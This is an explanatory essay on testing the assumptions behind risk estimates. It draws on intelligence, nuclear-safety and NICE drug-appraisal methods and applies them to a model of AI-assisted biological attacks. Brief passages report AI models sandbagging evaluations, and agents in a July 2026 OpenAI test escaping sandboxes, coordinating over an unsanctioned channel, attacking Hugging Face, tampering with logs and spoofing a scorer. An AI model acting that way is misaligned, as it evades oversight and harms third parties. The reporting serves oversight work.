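*A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the technique with the sniper who terrorised the Washington area in October 2002. The early consensus was that he was a white man with military experience, acting alone and driving a white van. The primer rates "male" and "alone" as highly likely given precedent, "white" as somewhat less likely, and military experience and the van as only possible. Investigators who wrote this down would have seen how risky it was to rule out anyone who didn't fit the description. The police eventually arrested two black men, one of them an army veteran, in a blue saloon car.

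The example is persuasive partly because its author knew the answer. Even so, the primer rated "acting alone" as highly likely, although it was false. The check wouldn't have identified the sniper, but it might have stopped investigators from discarding tips about pairs of men or blue cars.

Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a detailed key-assumptions check in a CIA paper, which tested four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, the analysts set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in the information, and what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that the assumption had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

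### How nuclear regulators decide what is key

The word "key" has a stricter meaning in nuclear safety, where a source of uncertainty is key if it could change the decision. Engineers use a probabilistic risk assessment, a large model of what can go wrong in a reactor, to estimate how often the core would be damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the result with its acceptance guidelines for tolerable risk. In the NRC handbook *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain how to treat the uncertainties in that comparison.

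This version is easier to apply than the CIA's because a reviewer can test it with arithmetic. She replaces the assumption with a plausible alternative, reruns the model, and checks whether the result crosses the threshold. If it doesn't, she can move on to the next assumption, even if this one is almost certainly wrong.

Drouin and colleagues sort model assumptions into four kinds by what they affect, and each kind needs a different test. The GovAI model contains all four.

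- An assumption may affect a single event. In the GovAI model, the judgement that O stays the same under AI coaching affects only O, so a reviewer can use an ordinary switching value.
- It may affect several events. The belief that few plots stay secret affects R in all three groups, so the three values have to move together.
- It may affect the model's logic. Allowing for larger organisations means adding a new branch, because no existing number represents them.
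- Several assumptions may matter only in combination, as L and R do for STEM graduates.

Some of the guidelines use two measures, the reactor's existing risk and the increase that a proposed change would cause. The same split is useful for AI because an assumption may affect baseline risk, marginal risk or both. If secret plots tripled every R, the hand-calculated baseline would rise from 0.16% to 0.49% and the marginal risk from about 1% to 2.9%. If AI coaching made people more willing to try, only the marginal risk would rise. Readers can't tell which of these has happened if a developer reports only the total.

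The handbook also has an appendix on the "state-of-knowledge correlation", engineers' term for errors that several inputs share. Suppose a reactor has three valves of the same make, and the 90% range for that make's failure rate spans a factor of ten. If the rate is higher than expected, it is higher for all three valves. An engineer who cubes the average rate would therefore underestimate the average chance that all three fail by a factor of about 4.3, even with good data on the valves.

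The NRC's *RG 1.200* describes how a nuclear plant's owner can show that its base risk model is sound enough for regulatory use. Once the owner has done so, the commission's staff can skip an in-depth review of that model and concentrate on key assumptions and on areas that peer reviewers flagged. AI risk chains have no agreed equivalent, so a reviewer has to check the arithmetic as well as the assumptions, as the two meanings of Righetti's O row showed.

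### Sensitivity auditing

Both procedures take the question as given. Saltelli proposed sensitivity auditing, in which reviewers also examine the question, who built the model, and why. This extends sensitivity analysis from the numbers in a model to the choices, often unstated, that its builders made before they had any numbers.

A sensitivity analysis tests only what the analyst chooses to vary. She may call an unimportant factor important (a type I error), call an important factor unimportant (type II), or analyse the wrong problem (type III). Better sampling helps with the first two kinds of error but not the third. For example, an AI developer makes a type III error if it calculates the risk from members of the public when the people with unfiltered access are its own contractors.

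Saltelli also borrows Jeroen van der Sluijs's term "lampposting" for the habit of scrutinising the uncertainties that matter least. It comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Users of the GovAI model could do the same by concentrating on L, which researchers can measure in a randomised trial. The definition of an AI lab coach depends on such a trial. R contributes far more to the spread, but it rests on a handful of known cases and can't be measured in a trial.

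He gives mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis as an example of a hidden assumption. Banks bundled thousands of home loans on the theory that they wouldn't all fail at once, which is true only if the failures are largely uncorrelated. That assumption was built into a formula that few buyers examined.

An auditor therefore asks for things that an ordinary reviewer might not, including the "pedigree" of each number (where it came from and who chose it) and enough of the model to rerun it. She also checks whether the model's builders are using it to explore a problem or as evidence for a decision, because a rough model may be fine for exploring.

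One political objection is that these checks can be used to slow regulation down. In 2006 the White House budget office proposed stricter rules for federal risk assessments, including a sensitivity analysis as a minimum requirement. One critic, Robert Shull, said the aim was to bog the process down in the name of transparency. The same could happen with AI, because a company that dislikes a regulator's estimate can always find another assumption to question. One defence is to use the test from nuclear regulation of whether an assumption could change the decision. The regulator can then set aside challenges to assumptions that couldn't.

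### Five assumptions in the GovAI model

The table applies the check to Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, using the hand-calculated chance of 1.14% a year and the illustrative 2% line. The last column gives each assumption's switching value.

| Assumption | Support | What would falsify it | Direction of the error | What would raise 1.14% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are alone or in very small groups | Righetti limits his question to them | Evidence that larger groups or states would use AI this way | Too low as a figure for all biological attacks | One extra capable attempt every 23 years |
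| No mitigations | It gives a figure before safeguards, for comparison | Tests showing that a developer's safeguards work | Too high for a protected model | Nothing, since safeguards only lower it |
| Factors are independent within each group | It is simple, and Righetti allows for one link by hand | Records showing that capable people are more (or less) likely to try | Usually too low | Capable STEM graduates being 2.7 times as likely to try as the rest |
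| Motivation is nearly fixed | Known cases are rare | A rise in plots as AI tools spread | Too low | R 1.8 times higher in all three groups |
| Past cases are a fair guide to R | Public databases and comparable crimes | Police files with many more foiled plots | Either, though secrecy makes it too low | Basing R for STEM graduates on attacks on presidents |

The first row involves an omitted pathway, so its effect adds to the total. For the total to reach 2%, other attackers would have to contribute 0.86% a year. At Righetti's 20% for E, that means 0.043 capable attempts a year, or one every 23 years, compared with one every 18 years from the people already in the model. This leaves a specific question for specialists, which is whether organisations could add that many attempts.

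The independence row needs some explanation. The model multiplies the share of STEM graduates who can do the laboratory work, 11%, by the average rate at which the group tries. That is correct if capable people are as likely to try as everyone else. Suppose instead that they are k times as likely, with the group's average unchanged. Their rate is then

average rate × k ÷ (0.11k + 0.89)

The estimate reaches 2% when this is 2.26 times the average rate, which happens at k = 2.7. That doesn't seem far-fetched, since someone who fails at laboratory work may give up on the idea. But people with the patience to master a difficult skill may instead be less inclined to mass murder, in which case k is below 1 and the model overstates the risk.

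"Nearly fixed" is a fairer description of motivation than "fixed", because Righetti doubles R for two of the three groups.

The choice between two defensible historical reference classes, for one input in one group, is enough to decide whether the release is tolerable. If the rate still doubles with AI coaching, the lower of Righetti's two estimates for STEM graduates, 0.01 attempts per million a year, puts the scenario at 0.7%, and the higher, 0.1, puts it at 2.7%. Relying on precedent can mislead, as it did in the sniper case, where it led investigators to expect a lone gunman.

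The tolerance line determines which assumptions are key. At 2%, the "no mitigations" row is not key, because the estimate is already below the line and safeguards would only lower it. At 1%, the estimate is above the line, so the developer would have to withhold a model without safeguards. That row becomes key, because safeguards that removed 14% of the added risk would reverse the decision. An increase in motivation beyond Righetti's doubling is no longer key, because it would only confirm the rejection. The doubling itself becomes key, because without it the estimate is 0.7%, which is below the line.

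A reviewer should therefore record whether an error in each assumption would make the risk look too low or too high before deciding which assumptions to pursue. In Righetti's model, most of the listed errors would make the risk look too low, but two (assuming no mitigations and assuming no help for defenders) would make it look too high, and a reviewer who looked only for optimism would miss them.

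### Evidence that the check works

Intelligence agencies adopted these techniques with very little testing. Artner and colleagues at the research organisation RAND interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or whether the techniques improved the analysis. Many analysts complained that the techniques took too long.

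The RAND team then read 63 intelligence papers: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council and 20 from a mix of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Only 18 showed signs of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios, and one was built around a key-assumptions check. Many of the council's papers listed their key assumptions at the front but offered no alternatives to them. Readers could therefore see the assumptions but not what would follow if they were wrong.

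The papers that used a structured technique were modestly better at separating assumptions from judgements, arguing logically and considering a range of outcomes. But the team graded papers partly on whether they considered alternatives, which a paper made of alternative scenarios does by definition. The reviewers relied on their own judgement and did not measure accuracy. Analysts may also have chosen structured techniques for broad, open-ended subjects, which suit such techniques. Artner and colleagues say the sample was too small to support conclusions about intelligence papers in general.

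Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing improved analysts' accuracy in one of two trials published in 2000 and had little effect in the other. In 2004, researchers at the Mitre Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. It reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional background in intelligence. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made a group more confident in its original view. Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve core techniques reportedly rated the last two methods more favorably. None of these experiments tested a key-assumptions check.

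In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock make the more fundamental criticism that biases come in opposite pairs, so a technique designed to correct one may cause the other. Analysts who learn to distrust their assumptions may become underconfident, and nobody measures whether this has happened. The four also question whether splitting a judgement into small pieces makes it more reliable, because each piece adds its own random error.

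Their first point applies directly to AI risk. If a reviewer challenges only the assumptions that make the risk look low, every successful challenge raises the estimate, whether or not the original was too low. She can guard against this by challenging just as hard the assumptions that make the risk look high, and by recording how far each challenge moved the estimate. The evidence doesn't justify treating a completed check as a sign that an estimate is accurate. A check is still worth doing because it takes a few hours and can turn up something like the one-in-23-years figure, which others can then dispute.

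### SaferAI's three falsified estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of whether an expert reviewer notices wrong numbers. In SaferAI's risk chains for cyberattacks, an outside specialist reviews the baseline estimates for each scenario. For one reviewer, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities and rewrote the reasoning to match. They warned him that the scenario might contain falsified values but gave no other details. He objected to all three altered probabilities.

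| Step in the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collection | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle to the attacker |

The experiment falls well short of supporting the researchers' conclusion that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. It had one reviewer, who knew to look for false values. If his chance of spotting a falsified estimate were only 37%, he would catch three out of three one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that his chance was above 80%, he would have had to catch fourteen in a row. Murray and colleagues print his comments on the three altered estimates but not on the other nine, so a reader can't tell whether he also objected to genuine ones.

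Two of the three changes made the attacker more successful, so they were pessimistic. Only the change from 90% to 25% was optimistic, and it was so large that a specialist could hardly miss it. The experiment therefore tested only once whether an optimistic input would be found, and the test was easy. A harder and more useful test would halve several probabilities at once, because errors of that size are the ones that distort the estimate in a long chain.

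All twelve estimates were also visible on the page. To test a key-assumptions check, researchers would have to delete a pathway from the model, or assume without saying so that two steps were independent, and see whether reviewers noticed.

### Assumptions in developers' reports

AI risk estimates also share the assumption that tests of a model reveal what it can do. Testers may fail to draw out its full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues describe this as a common cause that would make all their models underestimate the risk. They expect that its probability, if added to the models, would outweigh every other parameter. They haven't yet done the calculation, but a simple one shows why they might be right. If there is a one in five chance that the true risk is ten times what the tests suggest, and the tests are otherwise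 accurate, the expected risk is 2.8 times the tested figure.

Readers of developers' own documents can make similar assumptions. For instance, they might have assumed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters covered contractors' chats, which was false until April 2026. Someone could have checked this assumption about coverage by asking for a list of every route to the model and the filters running on each. The assumptions behind the safeguards themselves need a separate examination.

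METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to an outside key-assumptions check on such documents. METR criticized the support for the "very low" rating in the February 2026 report, but the rating may still be correct.

In November, METR had doubts about the early-warning threshold but still agreed that catastrophic risk was low, so the assumption that the models were still below the threshold was not key to the overall verdict. It would be key to any decision that depends on the threshold, such as when to add protections, and a reviewer should list it under that decision.

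## Assumption-based planning and pre-mortems

A key assumption may be true when a developer releases a model and false a year later. A key-assumptions check tests it on one date, so a reviewer also has to ask what could make it fail afterwards and how anyone would notice. Assumption-based planning, a method from the RAND Corporation, addresses both questions. A pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why, can reveal dangers that nobody had listed.

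### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose planners had been extending current trends up to 30 years ahead. Extrapolation works poorly when the future is very uncertain, as it was at the end of the Cold War, so *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from what the planners already believe. The method is mainly for improving an existing plan. An AI developer's plan might be to release a model with certain protections, and the risk estimate is part of the case for it.

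The planners list the assumptions behind the plan and pick out those that, if false, would force a significant change in it. Dewar calls these "load-bearing" in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book with the same title. They are much the same as key assumptions, and they can differ from the ones people care about most. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing. Its assumption that it would fight alongside allies was not, because its operations would not have changed if it had fought alone, even though it spent heavily on preparing to fight with them.

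The planners then look for load-bearing assumptions that a plausible event could break within the planning period. Without a fixed period, almost every assumption would count as vulnerable, because it could fail eventually. A developer that updates its estimate every six months can use six months as the period, but one that lets people download its model has no such end date, because it can't recall the copies.

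People tend to confuse what could happen with what they expect to happen. To find out what could happen, Dewar and colleagues asked sixteen experts to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. The experts had to guess what the Army's job now was, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought might matter. A reviewer could ask biosecurity specialists to imagine waking after two years' sleep and say what they would need to know before trusting the old estimate. A specialist who asks "Can anyone now download a model this good?" has found a vulnerable assumption.

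For each vulnerable assumption, the planners choose signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true (or to make it fail, if that would be better), and a hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date and an unreliable car, taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

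A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues struggled to find one for the assumption that the United States would remain the world's policeman, because even several United Nations peacekeeping missions in a row would not clearly show that it had given up that role. They also advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost.

Planners can wait for a signpost before taking an action if the signpost will come early enough, or if the action would be quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

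### Signposts for the GovAI estimate

The table applies the method to Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, again using the hand-calculated 1.14% yearly chance of an epidemic and the illustrative 2% tolerance line.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model (one that anyone can download) offers the same capability | An outside tester finds that one matches the developer's model on the same tests | Share those tests with makers of open-weight models before they release | Fund outbreak detection, which works whatever model an attacker uses |
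| Attempts stay as rare as past records suggest | Four or more new cases in a public database within three years | Report suspicious users to the police | Write stricter access rules in advance |
| The developer's tests showed the model's full ability | An outside trial gets 18% of STEM graduates through the laboratory stage, against 11% in the estimate | Give outside testers more time with the model | Keep the ability to restrict the model after release |

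Open-weight models usually catch up with the best closed ones after a delay, so the first assumption will probably fail eventually. When it does, the baseline risk rises from 0.16% towards the AI scenario's 1.14%. The closed model's marginal risk falls almost to zero, and so does the benefit of its safeguards, because attackers can use an open-weight model instead. A developer could then truthfully report a tiny marginal risk even though the total risk had risen sevenfold.

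The 18% signpost in the last row is halfway between the 11% used in the estimate and the switching value of 25%, at which the yearly chance reaches 2% if nothing else changes. A signpost at 25% would give no advance warning.

The signpost for attempts is likely to miss a real increase at first. The database mentioned earlier lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. At that rate, four or more cases in three years would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so false alarms would be rare. But if attempts became 1.8 times as frequent, enough to reach the 2% line, and recorded cases rose in proportion, four or more cases would appear in only 18% of three-year periods. Lowering the trigger to two cases would catch the change 64% of the time, but would also give a false alarm 34% of the time. Because the warning will probably come late, the developer should write the stricter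 access rules now.

### Isolated agents in July 2026

A load-bearing assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and put the agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes controls that were supposed to isolate the models from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation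 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

A made-up example shows how much an estimate can depend on assuming that agents are isolated. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering how to do some particular harm. If they are isolated, the average number able to do it is 0.12. If they share everything, there is an 11% chance that at least one makes the discovery, after which all 1,200 can use it, so the average is 136. Widening the range for the individual probability would not reveal this error, because it comes from treating the agents as separate.

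The signpost should have been any confirmed contact between an agent and something outside its sandbox, including another agent. No such contacts are expected, so a single one shows that the assumption has failed. The matching action is to stop the test, which can be done quickly.

A signpost is useful only if someone is watching it and has already agreed what to do when it appears. OpenAI had time to act on the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which its own technical report traced to May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments.

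Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs while attempting to trick the test's scorer, and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The count of contacts should therefore come from network records that the agents can't alter.

Although the right signpost is easier to choose in hindsight, anyone listing the test's assumptions could have written this one down beforehand, because isolation was part of the test's design. They could also have learned from other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions sandbox escapes at Anthropic and dozens more incidents that METR documented across the major AI companies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the week of the attack, so the history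 before 7 July rests mainly on OpenAI's account.

### Running a pre-mortem on an estimate

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for project teams. It takes about an hour, according to the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on one of Klein's books. Participants need to know the plan already. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and tells the group that it shows the plan was a complete and embarrassing disaster, but not why. The participants write down their own explanations. McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein, describes going round the room so that each person adds a reason nobody has given yet. The group then discusses fixes and early warning signs, which can serve as signposts.

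The announcement makes criticism part of the task, so people can raise problems without seeming disloyal. In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's story of a military software project. A member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

In a pre-mortem on a risk estimate, the reviewer might announce that the harm was a hundred times larger than forecast. She should say that deaths averaged a hundred times the forecast over ten years, because a single bad year can happen even if the estimate is right. Righetti's AI scenario has a median of 14,000 deaths a year, but an average epidemic in his model kills 2.5 million people, about 180 times as many. If she describes a single year, the participants can fairly reply that a 1-in-90 chance came up.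 On the model's central values, the chance of a ten-year average that high is below 1 in 200, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

The pre-mortem should include the people who built the estimate and people who know the subject but did not work on it. The reviewer should also run a session that assumes the harm turned out to be a hundred times smaller than estimated. Otherwise she will collect only reasons to raise the estimate.

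### What the trials measured

Management writers often claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. A City University of New York textbook repeats the figure, which comes from *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), a study of how people explain events. As Collins points out, the study did not assess the quality of people's reasons, so it can't show that they were correct more often.

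Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, assigned 178 students to five conditions and measured their confidence in a plan. Klein invented the pre-mortem. It reduced confidence more than a critique or a list of pros and cons did. However, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and an exercise that made them doubt everything would also lower it.

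Later trials had mixed results. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a plan for handling a possible security breach at their university. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, and the difference was large. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no difference between working alone and working in groups, but it was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

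Gandhi (2021) ran three much larger studies, with 2,260 participants in all, on basketball predictions, fantasy football and health goals, and a pilot study with 85 people on word puzzles. Compared with imagining success, a pre-mortem reduced overconfidence but worsened attribution bias, the habit of crediting oneself for good results and blaming circumstances for bad ones. The pre-mortem did not affect whether people acted to improve their results.

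*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports something similar in ten teams making video games. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their project might fail, and excessive complexity was a common one, yet few teams simplified their games. All ten teams did a pre-mortem, so there was no comparison group.

Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US government nuclear sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that they were very good at drawing out risks. That conclusion rests on the users' own judgement, not on a controlled trial.

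As with other structured techniques, there is little evidence that a pre-mortem makes estimates more accurate. There is better evidence that it makes an overconfident team less sure of itself. The studies by Gandhi and by Roose and colleagues also suggest that reviewers should require the team to respond to every reason on the list, either by changing the model or by writing down why it has not.

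### From an answer to a scenario

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* describes a risk nobody has identified as "implicitly assumed and unmanaged". A pre-mortem can identify a pathway missing from a model, and assumption-based planning can show when a pathway that was safe to leave out must be added. The table gives four possible answers from a pre-mortem on the GovAI model.

| Explanation for the larger harm | Change to the model | Yearly chance, now 1.14% |
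|---|---|---|
| Police had kept many plots secret | Raise R in all three groups | 2% if R is 1.8 times higher |
| Each attempt inspired others | Divide the number of attempts by 1 − c | 2% if c is 0.43 |
| Hospitals were already full because of a natural epidemic | Raise E and D together in some years | 1.25% if E doubles one year in ten |
| A well-funded organisation was responsible | Add a fourth group of attackers | 2.14% if it adds one capable attempt every 20 years |

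Only the secret plots could have come from varying the existing numbers. The row on inspired attempts needs a new input, c, the average number of further attempts each attempt inspires. Those attempts inspire others in turn, so the total is multiplied by 1 + c + c² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − c) when c is below 1. This assumes the imitators are as capable as the people they copy. Specialists can then discuss whether every ten attempts would inspire four more.

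The reviewer may not know whether the organisation in the last row exists. She can include it as a switch that turns the pathway on in some simulation runs and off in the others. If she gives it a 20% chance, the average yearly risk is

1.14% + 0.2 × 1.0% = 1.34%

This is below the 2% line, but it averages an 80% chance of 1.14% and a 20% chance of 2.14%. She should report both scenarios as well as the average, because someone deciding on a release may care about the one-in-five chance of being over the line. The 2.14% scenario also needs a signpost, such as a criminal case against a group with a laboratory. If such a case appears, she raises the 20% and recalculates.

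No group will think of every pathway, but two groups working separately can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose one group finds 12 missing pathways, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's pathways, so if it finds about half of everything, there are about 20 in total. Together the groups have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals they catch again. The true number remaining is probably higher than four, because both groups will tend to find the obvious pathways.

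## How NICE's reviewers take apart manufacturers' cost-effectiveness models

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England must pay for. The manufacturer submits a model to show that its drug is worth the price. An independent team, often from a university, then routinely looks for assumptions that favour the drug, changes them and recalculates. These reviewers use many of the techniques described so far, on models whose builders benefit if the estimated cost per unit of health gained is low.

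### The ratio and the threshold

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine the length of a patient's life with its quality. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year at half that quality counts as 0.5. To judge a drug, NICE compares it with current treatment and calculates the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (cost with new drug − cost with current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new drug − QALYs with current treatment)

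A drug that costs £18,000 more per patient and adds 0.75 QALYs has a ratio of £24,000 per QALY. A lower ratio means better value.

The tolerance line is a range, from £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Under the methods manual of NICE (2022), last updated in March 2026, a committee normally bases its decision on the ratio if it is below £25,000. Within the range, the committee also weighs how certain the ratio is and whether the drug has benefits that QALYs do not capture. Above £35,000, the case for the drug has to be stronger as the ratio rises. NICE does not set an exact limit because a new drug displaces other care from the NHS's fixed budget, and nobody knows exactly how much health that care would have produced. Committees can also count each QALY as 1.2 or 1.7 when the illness is severe. The larger weight has the same effect as raising the top of the range to £59,500.

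Until the end of March 2026 the range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The government ordered the increase, and NICE (2026) applied it immediately to new and ongoing appraisals. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, says it is the first rise since NICE began work in 1999 and links it to a trade deal with the United States. She estimates that the deal will cost about £3 billion. She says that money could buy 618,000 QALYs if the NHS spent it on prevention, or roughly a third as many if it went to treatment. That implies about £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment. If those figures are right, when the NHS funds a drug at £25,000 per QALY, it loses more health elsewhere than it gains from the drug. NICE expects the higher range to add three to five recommendations a year to the current total of about 70.

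### The manufacturer's interest in the answer

It makes sense for the manufacturer to build the model, since it usually ran the trials and holds the patient data. NICE wants each company to make the "best plausible case" for its product. The company has a lot at stake, because the NHS normally has to fund a recommended drug within three months. A lower cost-effectiveness ratio also lets the company defend a higher price.

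Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, measured how company funding relates to results in 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021, 30% of which were company-funded. Where the new treatment was both better and more expensive, the cost-effectiveness ratio was 33% lower in company-funded analyses than in the others (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), after adjusting for disease and study design. A 33% reduction would lower a ratio of £37,000 to about £25,000. Lowering each of six multiplied inputs by 6.5% would have the same effect.

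Some of the gap may not come from bias. Companies may mostly pay for analyses of drugs they already expect to do well, and the data did not show whether each study had compared the drug with the right alternative. But Xie and Zhou found a significant gap only in analyses that relied on models, not in those that used costs and outcomes recorded alongside a trial, where the analyst chooses fewer inputs. This suggests that the freedom to choose inputs contributes to the gap, though most of the analyses used models, so the study was less likely to detect a small gap among the rest.

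Statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, are a more extreme case. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a systematic review, every company-sponsored study favoured the sponsor's drug, even against competing statins. If two rival companies compared the same two statins at the same prices, they reached opposite conclusions, so at least one of them was wrong.

### From submission to decision

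The appraisal of rivaroxaban, a drug used to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, shows how far a cost-effectiveness ratio can move. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017), a study of 100 appraisals completed between 2009 and 2014, describes this appraisal. The deadlines and rules below are NICE's current ones.

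After NICE invites a company to submit evidence, the company has 56 days to do so. If it sends an executable model, it must give NICE full access to the code, and the model must match the written submission. In the rivaroxaban model, the drug's cost-effectiveness ratio against warfarin, the older drug, was £18,883.

NICE and the reviewers then have 21 days to send questions and request extra analyses, and the company has 14 days to answer. If the evidence is still inadequate after all reasonable requests, NICE can end the appraisal without a recommendation.

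The reviewers, whom NICE now calls the external assessment group, write their own report. In *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer*, one such group lists its tasks as checking the evidence against NICE's methods, judging the company's interpretation, and pointing out other evidence or interpretations. The group also changed several key assumptions in the company's model to see how the cost-effectiveness ratio changed.

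Carroll and colleagues sort the changes reviewers make to a company's model into four kinds. Reviewers fix unequivocal errors. They correct violations, where the company has departed from NICE's rules or good practice. They test matters of judgement, where another assumption would be just as reasonable. They may also combine their preferred assumptions into their own base case.

For pemetrexed, a lung-cancer drug, the company's cost-effectiveness ratio was £33,732. The reviewers found a small arithmetic error in the share of patients who went on to two later drugs, and correcting it raised the ratio to £33,817. They then changed each disputed item separately before making all the changes together, which raised the extra cost by 35% and cut the QALY gain by 2%, for a ratio of £47,239. (Those percentages give about £46,500, so one of them must be slightly off.) Almost all of the increase came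 from costs, so a committee that discussed only how well the drug worked would have missed the main dispute.

The table shows how much individual changes moved the ratio in pemetrexed's appraisal and two others. The cancer drug in the middle rows was tested in the PRIMA trial. Its starting ratio of roughly £16,000 is calculated from the increases Carroll and colleagues quote.

| Drug | Reviewers' change | Kind of change | Effect on the ratio |
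|---|---|---|---|
| Pemetrexed | Correct the share of patients on two later drugs | Error | +£85 (0.3%) |
| Pemetrexed | All changes together | Own base case | +£13,507 (40%) |
| Drug in the PRIMA trial | Apply a percentage to the right group of patients | Error | +£19 (0.1%) |
| Drug in the PRIMA trial | Discount future costs and benefits once a year | Violation | +£370 (about 2%) |
| Drug in the PRIMA trial | Give two periods of remission the same quality of life | Judgement | About +11% |
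| Trastuzumab | Assume equally frequent heart checks with both treatments | Judgement | Rises to £50,816 |
| Trastuzumab | Change three assumptions, which also changes the comparator | Own base case | Rises to £66,982 |

Most of the difference in these examples came from reasonable-looking judgements, and very little from outright mistakes. But Carroll and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, and they say nobody has yet assessed how much errors distort company ratios in general.

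For rivaroxaban, the reviewers ran 21 analyses against warfarin.

| Stage of the rivaroxaban appraisal | Ratio per QALY |
|---|---|
| Company's submission | £18,883 |
| Reviewers' preferred base cases | Up to £62,568 |
| Committee's first meeting | Likely up to £62,568 |
| Company's new analysis after the draft guidance | £2,870 |
| Committee's final view | £2,870 to £29,500 |

The committee approved the drug without settling on a single cost-effectiveness ratio. It only needed to find the whole plausible range acceptable, and the top of the range was just below the £30,000 limit at the time. The company's second estimate was less than a sixth of its first, so a manufacturer's new analysis needs as much scrutiny as its original.

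If the committee turns a drug down, NICE tells the company which assumptions it prefers. The company then has seven days to say whether it accepts them and will offer a bigger discount. It gets only one such chance at this stage, and if it won't lower its price enough, it can expect a refusal. In the appraisals that Carroll and colleagues studied, companies offered a discount scheme after the draft guidance in 23 cases, and the recommendation became more favourable in 15.

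### The usual points of attack

A made-up drug shows why reviewers concentrate on a few assumptions. Patients on current treatment die at a constant rate of 0.4 a year, so they live 2.5 years on average. The new drug lowers the rate to 0.28, so patients live 3.57 years. At a quality of life of 0.7, the extra 1.07 years are worth 0.75 QALYs. The drug adds £18,000 to the cost, so the ratio is £24,000 per QALY. The example ignores discounting and assumes that living longer adds no cost.

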